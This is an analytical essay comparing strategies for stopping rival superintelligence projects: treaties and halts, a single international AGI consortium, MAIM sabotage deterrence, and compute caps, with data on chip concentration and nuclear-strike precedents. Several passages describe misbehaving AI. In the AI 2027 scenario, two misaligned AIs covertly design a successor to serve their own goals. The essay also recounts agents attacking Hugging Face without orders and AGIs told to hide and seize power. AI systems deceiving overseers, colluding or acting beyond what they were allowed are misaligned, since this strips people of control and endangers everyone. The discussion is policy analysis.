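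Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a milder version in an essay for Persuasion in June 2026. The US would ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international prohibition, whose members would use measures such as export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter outsiders. To argue that this is feasible, he points out that people were equally pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the nuclear record is weaker support for a ban on building something, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those failures, but Miotti believes a single superintelligence could be fatal.

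#### How the halt could end

The agreement would have no expiry date. Under the proposal, governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years and broadly agreed that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project.

A halt could also begin gradually. The drafters sketch a route that starts with joint declarations and research on verification, moves on to confidential disclosures about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and later introduces binding limits. They also recommend hotlines between the two governments, which took a small step of this kind when they agreed to one in September 2026.

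The treaty proposal acknowledges several drawbacks. The world would lose some of AI's benefits, the US would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments would also gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. But the proposal argues that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater danger to freedom. This argument works best for readers who expect developers to succeed at alignment, because no one would control a misaligned superintelligence.

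### One project with the sole right to build

Governments could instead begin with the globally monitored project that MIRI would leave until the end of a halt. They would set up one institution allowed to build advanced AI and ban everyone else from building it. This would end the race without giving up on the technology, and it would offer jobs to researchers who might otherwise be tempted to join a secret project.

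In 2023, Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced projects, while companies could keep building narrow systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes the moratorium as applying above a certain amount of computing power. The world could benefit from safe AI but would have to wait for "godlike" systems until experts and policymakers were confident in them.

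Whether such a consortium works depends heavily on its voting rules and on who holds the AI's weights. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is one of two existing organisations that serve as precedents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, is among those who have called for a "CERN for AI". At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing council, the laboratory publishes its results, and other countries are free to build their own accelerators. An exclusive AGI project could copy only the voting rule, because publishing the weights would give everybody the technology and rival laboratories would have to close. Even the voting rule would be hard to copy, because the US would contribute most of the chips, yet a majority of smaller countries could outvote it on every decision.

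Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network, gave votes in proportion to investment. The American company Comsat began with about 61%. The members owned the satellites jointly, but each owned its own ground stations. In an AGI project on this pattern, the consortium would hold the weights and its members would use the model remotely. Intelsat's members could later set up separate systems after consulting the others, so an AGI version would need a stricter rule. Washington would find weighted votes much easier to accept than equal ones. Beijing would have little reason to join as a minority partner, and without China the project would look much like the alliance that Amodei wants.

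MIRI's draft suggests another answer, which is to give each of the two leading powers a veto. Either could then stop the project from training or using a model it didn't trust, although a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, might paralyse the project. Votes also matter less if the only copy of the weights is on one member's territory, because that government could seize the data centre and run the model itself. The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, but their scientists would still return home knowing how to build another model.

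A joint project also has to solve alignment, and making it international doesn't help much with that. The project can go slowly, because it has no competitors as long as the ban holds. But MIRI's drafters object that nobody, including an international body, knows how to align a superintelligence, so they would not let anyone build one yet. Miotti now seems to agree. In his 2026 essay, he calls a prohibition "the only solution", since he sees no technical way for people to stay in control of AIs vastly smarter than themselves.

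### A collective act carried out by AI systems

Seth Herd thinks developers can probably make AGIs that follow their owners' orders, but he worries about what the owners will do with them (*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, 2024).

If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to melt the world's GPUs with nanomachines. It would have to sabotage other projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, so its owners may not dare to try. If they don't, more and more people will acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, and eventually somebody will tell one to hide, build up its strength and take over.

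Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players play only once. In a repeated game, each player has a reason to cooperate because the others can punish cheating in the next round. If a surprise attack with AGI is decisive, there is no next round, and everybody has a reason to strike before somebody else does. He thinks humanity might survive for a while with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely. If each owner had a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, nine owners would get through a decade without one about 40% of the time, and fifty owners less than 1% of the time. (These numbers are illustrative.)

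Herd proposes a collective pivotal act. While there are few AGIs and their owners have similar values, the owners could agree to prevent anyone from building more. He hopes that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely to win over other governments. They would then use their AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. A coalition of AGIs might have to watch everyone, and Herd isn't sure that encryption could preserve people's privacy. Later, the AGI would help solve the harder problem of aligning a sovereign AGI, which would take over before a tyrant gained control of the others.

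The plan depends on leaders cooperating once they understand the danger, and Herd asks readers to help him judge how likely that is. He also came to think that the first owners of an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky. Fear might lead them to cooperate, but it could also lead them to act alone, especially if they don't share the values of the next group to get an AGI. An agreement made beforehand would improve the odds of cooperation, and Herd hopes for political pressure to reach one.

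The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how a treaty enforced by AI might go wrong. In one of its two endings, the race continues, and the US and China each have a misaligned superintelligence that their leaders trust. The two AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve people in both nations. Factories in both countries start making tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1. But the two AIs have designed it to serve their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

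This is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a deal would fail, but it does illustrate a weakness in the idea. Each government would check that the shared AI wasn't secretly loyal to the other, and an AI loyal to neither could pass both checks. To rely on their own AIs to design and inspect it, people would need to have solved alignment already. Herd assumes they have, at least for AIs that follow orders, while MIRI wants a treaty because it expects they won't solve it.

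### What the time would be for

One objection to a halt is that it only postpones the problem, even if the careless projects stop too. Governments need a way to use the extra time, and MIRI suggests two.

The draft agreement sets the time aside for alignment research and for political problems that would remain even if alignment turned out to be easy, such as mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Scientists could study existing models during the halt but couldn't train stronger ones. Amodei objected to the pause proposals of 2023 on the grounds that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. If alignment problems change in kind as AI gets stronger, years spent studying the models of 2026 might not reveal the most important problems.

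According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They think humanity should first make some people smarter, for example by copying human brains into computers, and let them work on the problem. Soares adds that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to build a superintelligence, but that it is much easier to tell whether enhancing people has worked. He doesn't want a permanent ban, because he would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence.

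This fits MIRI's view that the problem is too hard for the people now working on it, but it makes the halt depend on a second technology that may take decades. Smarter people could also be dangerous, and a few thousand of them under one government would worry its rivals. If the reader who expected sudden progress from new approaches is right, a halt might need to last only a few years, and ordinary scientists could use that time well.

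Others would instead use the time to have AI do the alignment research, and think a short pause might then be enough. MIRI's drafters concede that this might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, more capable ones would be riskier to build, and researchers would have to either trust the AIs' help or find a way to get honest work out of AIs they didn't trust. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree on the same point.

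Delay also leads to deaths if AI would have cured diseases. One critic of the *TIME* article, who put the risk of ruin at about 1%, thought that strict limits on AI could slow progress against ageing enough to cause between 100 million and a billion avoidable deaths. Another reader replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research, but that is fewer than the deaths the critic expected from delay. If a halt removed the whole risk and only people alive today counted, it would save more lives than it lost if the risk were above 1.25% on the critic's low estimate, or 12.5% on the high one. The threshold is much lower if future generations count, and higher if the halt might not work.

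## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers can hold each other back without a treaty because each can already wreck the others' AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the standoff they expect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return.

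### Why a rival would not wait

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduces the argument to three claims. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity he makes the US the leader and China the state that feels threatened:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects, badly enough to delay them by at least six months.
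3. The US backs down rather than risk a world war.

The same logic works with the roles swapped, or with Russia in China's place. Russia might have more reason to attack, since it has little chance of competing in AI.

The first claim depends on how far ahead the leader gets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than rivals could counter them, perhaps including weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. No promise to use this power peacefully would reassure Russia or China. They expect this advantage to emerge during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without humans, because a lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. The risk of losing control of AI also rises then, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

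Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure that anyone will get so far ahead. They think progress may stay gradual, China may steal the leading models, and nuclear forces may survive whatever a superintelligence can do to them. A reader defending the MAIM paper replied that this doesn't contradict it, since states have less reason to sabotage each other while the gap stays small. That's fair, but it means MAIM starts to work only when a state can see a large gap coming. Delaney points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so the US might build it before they saw any reason to act.

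The second claim rests on how exposed AI projects are to sabotage. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs have poor security, and a great power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by taking time and money from its AI work. On this view, every great power can already stop the others' bids for dominance.

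### From spying to missile strikes

A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it found one alarming, it could secretly degrade the training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. Delaney's list also includes killing leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the US to disable electronics across the country, though he thinks China is far less likely to do these things than to hack.

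Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this standoff to arise by default, but they think keeping it from turning into a war will take work. They want the powers to tell each other which projects they would attack and to develop ways to check on each other's projects, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival might see it as a drastic escalation.

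The argument for keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage is that a state that can't hack a project may decide to bomb it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

But weak security also makes theft easier. The same reader who defended the paper counted the theft of a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also gives a second project a dangerous model, which a pivotal act should prevent. The advice also conflicts with the plan for a leading alliance, which depends on keeping weights secret.

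### A limit that nobody has signed

MAIM avoids some of the worst problems of the other plans. It doesn't require trusting an AGI to stop rival projects, since cyberattacks and missiles can do that, or winning a vote, or waiting for China to join a treaty. Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible, but MAIM's proponents think a large lead would provoke an attack on the leading project.

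Sabotage is unilateral in the strict sense, since each state decides alone and acts without its target's consent. RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to it on roughly these grounds in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world with AI is the coercive act, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. Because every great power can make the same threat, they expect a result much like a mutual limit, in which nobody tries for dominance.

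A government threatened with sabotage may doubt that MAIM limits both sides. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by MAIM's proponents, tells American readers that MAIM is designed to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. Beijing could reasonably take this to mean American advantage.

MAIM's limit would also be narrower than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. It discourages attempts to pull far ahead, especially through a recursion, but the US and China could both keep building stronger AI as long as neither left the other behind. If both then built a misaligned superintelligence at about the same time, a balance of power between them wouldn't help anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. By Arbital's standard, that makes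 it a way to buy time for a pivotal act rather than a pivotal act itself.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks most of them or may lack them. Four points matter most:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state can see | Incoming missiles, in time to respond | Large data centres and chip purchases, but not reliably what the AI can do |
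| What crosses the line | A nuclear attack | No single event; fully automated AI research is the main candidate |
| How certain the response is | Nearly certain, because enough weapons survive a first strike | Doubtful, because the state that responds risks a war |
| Whether a strike settles the matter | Yes, because it devastates the attacker | Perhaps not, because developers can restore saved models and rebuild |

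Hendrycks and Khoja say this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disrupting a project before it succeeds, which they compare to US efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore doesn't require a state to be able to strike back after being hit. It also doesn't require the victim to be able to identify the saboteur, since a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever makes it fail.

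They are right about those two features, but the four in the table still matter. A state that acts first needs better information than one that waits for missiles, because it has to judge what a project will become. Their point about anonymous sabotage is also hard to reconcile with their argument that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. If the US doesn't know who damaged a training run, or blames a software fault, it won't learn what China objects to.

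### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe because spies and satellites are best at finding chips and data centres, while new algorithms and more efficient training can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with much less hardware than American developers used, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, also published his reply to Arnold.

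A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design that gives China a decisive lead. Each side knows that the other faces this uncertainty, which creates pressure to strike first. If the US thinks China is about to attack because China believes a US breakthrough is near, waiting looks dangerous to the US even if no breakthrough is near.

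A spy who gets close enough to a lab to judge its progress can usually steal its methods too, so the target can't tell whether the spying is meant to keep the peace or to help a rival win the race. A developer that fears sabotage also has good reason to understate what its models can do. Arnold thinks China may find spying easier for now because security at Western labs is lax, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing open-weight models.

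Small projects are the hardest to detect. If better methods let a team train a dangerous model on a few scattered clusters, there may be no large data centre for a rival to watch or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that AI-assisted verification will help by the time AI needs less hardware, but Arnold objects that those tools don't exist yet. The reader who defended the paper suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated so that it stayed vulnerable. Two governments could perhaps do that, but a private group working in secret has no reason to, and rivals may not know it exists, in which case they can't threaten it.

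Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but deny that MAIM causes the problem. They predict that states racing to superintelligence would spy on each other, make mistakes and consider sabotage anyway, and argue that it is better to have agreed signals and inspections when they do. If states would attack each other even without MAIM, it could make the attacks rarer and milder. But attacking a civilian data centre is far outside normal behaviour in peacetime, and if that would otherwise stop states from attacking, persuading them that sabotage is legitimate creates a new danger. Delaney's advice to supporters of MAIM includes making China more worried about a race to superintelligence, which suggests that the standoff may not arise by default.

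### Where the line is

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which the institute published as its author's own view, tests the proposal against seven conditions from general deterrence theory. Three concern the red line, the step that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing it, others must be able to tell when someone has crossed it, and everyone must know where it is. The other four concern the threatened state. It must believe that the others can carry out their threat, believe that they are willing to, stand to lose more than it could gain, and take such costs into account.

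According to the essay, the main weakness is the red line. It is set at fully automated AI research, which is about the last point at which anyone could intervene, and a state that reached it might go from permitted work to a decisive weapon before others could react. Developers can also approach the line in small steps, with each new model doing slightly more of the research, so that no single step seems worth a war. Setting the line earlier doesn't help much, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too. Even its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be, and they can improve it further after training.

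The plan is also circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten targets it can see, such as its rival's other AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. But as MIRI's essay says, governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

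Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that the US might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

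These examples show that a vague line can deter, but they all involve acts that people notice when they happen, such as causing a blackout or flying a jet into another country's airspace. A lab that lets AI do 80% of its research this year and 90% next year looks much the same from outside. The power grid is also weak evidence, since states may have avoided attacking it for reasons that have little to do with nuclear threats.

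*Refining MAIM* would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Both are easier to see and stop. But states would then prevent advanced AI altogether and give up some of its benefits, which brings the proposal close to a halt enforced by threats.

### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

Sabotage also has to do enough damage. Developers watch their training runs closely and keep saved copies, so an attack on a run may set them back only to the last good copy. A cyberattack on hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment at different sites before somebody turned off the power. Bombing would also have to hit many sites, and it is much more likely to start a war.

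*Refining MAIM* draws on its author's experience of exercises in which players act out an AI race between the US and China. The players commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed AI progress on both sides, but espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes never stopped it. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of such games depend on what their designers assume about sabotage. Even so, they fit the view that sabotage is better at slowing a rival's project than at stopping it.

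The threat of sabotage may not deter a government that expects to gain control of the world. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy its project, so it might as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values success at 100 times what the attempt costs and considers only the average outcome. Sabotage would have to stop the project more than 99% of the time for giving up to be the better choice. Less reliable sabotage might be enough to deter a cautious government, but one that thought its rival was about to win might go ahead even with less than a 1% chance of success.

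The obvious remedy is to threaten something besides the project. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which convinces a state that its attempt will fail, from punishment, which leaves it worse off even if the attempt succeeds. According to MIRI's essay, MAIM is likely to shift from denial to punishment because denial isn't reliable enough, and punishment brings a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

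Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if a rival keeps racing. Threats to sabotage a recursion would push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. If it refused to negotiate and continued despite milder attacks, others would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, but milder sabotage would already have failed by then, so they come close to accepting that denial alone may not be enough.

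A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the US said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the US could refuse MAIM altogether by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without clear red lines. Backing down might also be politically hard for American leaders, since their opponents would call it giving in to blackmail.

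In his later review, Delaney gives his first claim about a 70% chance of being true, and each later claim about a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how modest a success he has in mind. Six months is slightly less than the current US lead over China, and far less than the halt MIRI wants.

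### What happened in 2026

The proponents predicted in TIME that MAIM would become "the default regime" as nations recognised the possibility. In 2026 there was little public sign of this. Amodei wrote in September that AI was helping to build its own successors. People still directed much of the work, so this was not a full recursion, but it ought to have alarmed a rival watching for one. Beijing criticised Amodei's plan in public and then agreed to the incident hotline. Washington tightened its chip controls. MIRI had already asked in a 2025 essay why states had gone no further than export controls, and what would make them do so.

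This doesn't refute the theory, because the early steps are secret, and a government that had corrupted a rival's training run would be unlikely to announce it. But a threat can't deter a rival that hasn't heard it, and official statements from Washington are evidence against the theory. When Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, he accepted the premise that AI could decide who dominates, but he concluded that the US should race.

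Other events have made the standoff look harder to manage. Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a state should punish if "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacked it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July came close to this, since nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer, Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or the first step of an American sabotage campaign. Anthropic has also postponed a major training run, partly to improve its security. Better security makes sense for a company worried about theft, but it also makes milder sabotage less likely to work.

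Two of the RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the US to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their aim is for the US to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. These preparations don't require anyone to judge a rival's progress or attack its data centres. But they don't stop any project, so if a single unaligned AGI would be fatal, the US would have to survive its rivals' mistakes in building AGI as well as their weapons.

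## Whether rivals could be stopped, and for how long

Anyone who tries to stop rival AGI projects, by force or by agreement, has to deal with the same five things:

- AI chips, both those running in data centres and those still in storage
- the factories that can make more chips
- published methods for training AI
- the weights of existing models, wherever somebody has a copy
- the people who know how to build the next model

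Most proposals target chips and factories, because these are physical and relatively few companies control them. Knowledge is much harder to take away, so an effort to stop rivals by restricting only hardware will weaken as people learn to do more with less of it.

### How concentrated the hardware is

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The database leaves out chips from smaller designers, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

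Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million were probably running. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit to data centres or waiting to be installed, so a stop that reached only working data centres would have missed a fifth to two-fifths of the total.

A stop can fail even if it misses far fewer chips than that. One per cent of the chips sold by then is 200,000 H100-equivalents. At half their theoretical speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a month. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about that many to train Grok 4 in 2025, though it calls the figure speculative. Somebody would still have to bring the chips together and connect them.

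Chip production is much more concentrated than chip ownership. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC King of Data Center AI* puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the market for logic chips in AI data centres at "essentially 100%". This slightly overstates its share, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes chips for phones and cars, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

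An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make, and advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic chips. Governments that agreed to stop making AI chips could therefore restrict packaging and memory without affecting most other electronics. Shutting the most advanced factories by force would be far more disruptive, because most of what they make has nothing to do with AI.

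A ban on chip production would stop rivals from adding computing power, but they could keep using the chips they already had. AI chips generally last several years, and about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old at the end of 2025, because the stock had tripled that year.

### Who could switch it off

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. The US government could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips by giving orders to a few companies under its own law. An AI company has no such authority, so to stop its rivals it would have to break into or attack the same equipment.

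Stopping only the leading developers would leave a lot of AI hardware untouched. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at the end of 2025. This was probably less than half of the AI computing power in use. The rest was used by smaller developers and for recommendation systems, image generators and many other purposes, and a new owner could use much of it to develop AGI.

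The buildings are less concentrated than their owners. Epoch AI's *Data centers* tracks 99 AI sites, most of them in the US. The five largest are:

| Site | Owner | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
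| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

The 99 tracked sites together hold about 46% of the world's running AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The five largest account for 28% of the tracked sites' power capacity, so they probably hold around an eighth of the world total. Much of the untracked computing power may be in sites under 100 megawatts, which are easier to overlook but can still be large. At the density of the five largest, 100 megawatts can power roughly 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents.

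China has much less hardware, but American law can't reach what it has. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The site uses Huawei's own chips, so cutting off the supply of Nvidia chips wouldn't stop it.

### What a stop can't collect

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and one surviving copy is enough to restore it. Closed models are harder to obtain, but their owners keep backups. An engineer who discussed pivotal acts online pointed out that companies routinely keep copies offline and off site to protect against ransomware. They also keep spare computers in storage. A cyberattack on running systems might miss both the backups and the spare computers.

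Published methods are just as hard to withdraw. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing modern language models with an older design, the LSTM. Most of the gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. Researchers everywhere have known about both for years, so a ban on publishing would keep only newer ideas from rivals.

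Progress that comes from better training data is easier to interrupt. The essay attributes much of AI progress to such data, and leading developers spend billions on data and on practice environments for their models. The firms that supply these have offices, staff and customers, so a government could regulate them much more easily than it could suppress an idea researchers already know.

Deciding what to do about the researchers would be harder. A government can offer them other work or forbid them to continue. But if they are in another country whose leaders want AGI more than ever, destroying their equipment may not achieve much.

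### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have several times tried to stop a weapons programme by force. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel expected to produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the attack blocked that route to a bomb, but Iraq then set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. By one widely repeated estimate, its nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

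The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb before Israel attacked its Osirak reactor in 1981, and that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. She also found that it forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Israel may have gained years or no time at all, depending on what Iraq would have done with the reactor, which was under international inspection and had French technicians on site. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and the programme was ended only by the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

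Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the US and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, roughly a tenth of those Iran was using to enrich uranium there. American officials told reporters that the sabotage had set Iran's nuclear program back 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts doubted that it caused much delay, because inspectors reported that Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising. Most of the centrifuges survived even though the attackers had designed the worm for one kind of equipment whose details they knew.

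In June 2025 Israel, and then the US, bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Iran responded to the attack by suspending cooperation with his inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and this made it harder to tell how well the attack had worked.

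The US and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, only eight months after President Trump had declared its main nuclear sites "obliterated". The nuclear programme was again one of their stated reasons, but they had wider aims this time, so the new war doesn't prove that the earlier strikes failed.

The effects of force have sometimes lasted longer. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria depended on foreign help and soon fell into civil war. Iraq and Iran had more people who could continue their nuclear work.

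An AI industry would be harder to destroy than any of these programmes, because it is spread over far more sites and its most valuable products are files that can be copied. But it would be easier to cut off from supplies, since Iran could make its own centrifuges and hardly anyone can replace TSMC as a chipmaker. The nuclear record is also a weak guide to what a superhuman AI could do, since such an AI might find and shut down every site, and do so again whenever somebody rebuilt one. Rivals would then stay stopped only as long as the AI kept watching, and its owners would have to keep trusting it.

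### How long a cap on computing power would last

A cap on the size of training runs would also weaken with time, even if everyone obeyed it. Suppose a treaty limits every run to 1/100 of the computing power a dangerous system would need today. If algorithmic efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, the same system will need 1/*g*ᵗ as much after *t* years. It will fit under the cap when *g*ᵗ reaches 100, so the cap will stop it for ln 100 / ln *g* years.

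Researchers disagree widely about *g*. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, treated better methods as equivalent to more data and a larger model, and estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI also lists a later estimate, by Ho and others, of sixfold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate is a 16-fold drop a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author considered more informative gives a 60-fold drop.

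| Efficiency gain per year | Source | How long the cap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Later estimate listed by Epoch AI | 2.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

The estimates are even less certain than this table suggests. The newsletter essay's central guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The cap would last two years at the central rate, but it could plausibly last anywhere from 14 months to more than six years.

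A cap ten times stricter, at 1/1,000 of what a dangerous system needs, would last only 50% longer, which is about 15 more months at a sixfold annual rate. To keep the same margin indefinitely, the authorities would have to divide the cap by *g* every year, and it would soon interfere with ordinary uses of AI.

#### Why a halt would slow the gains

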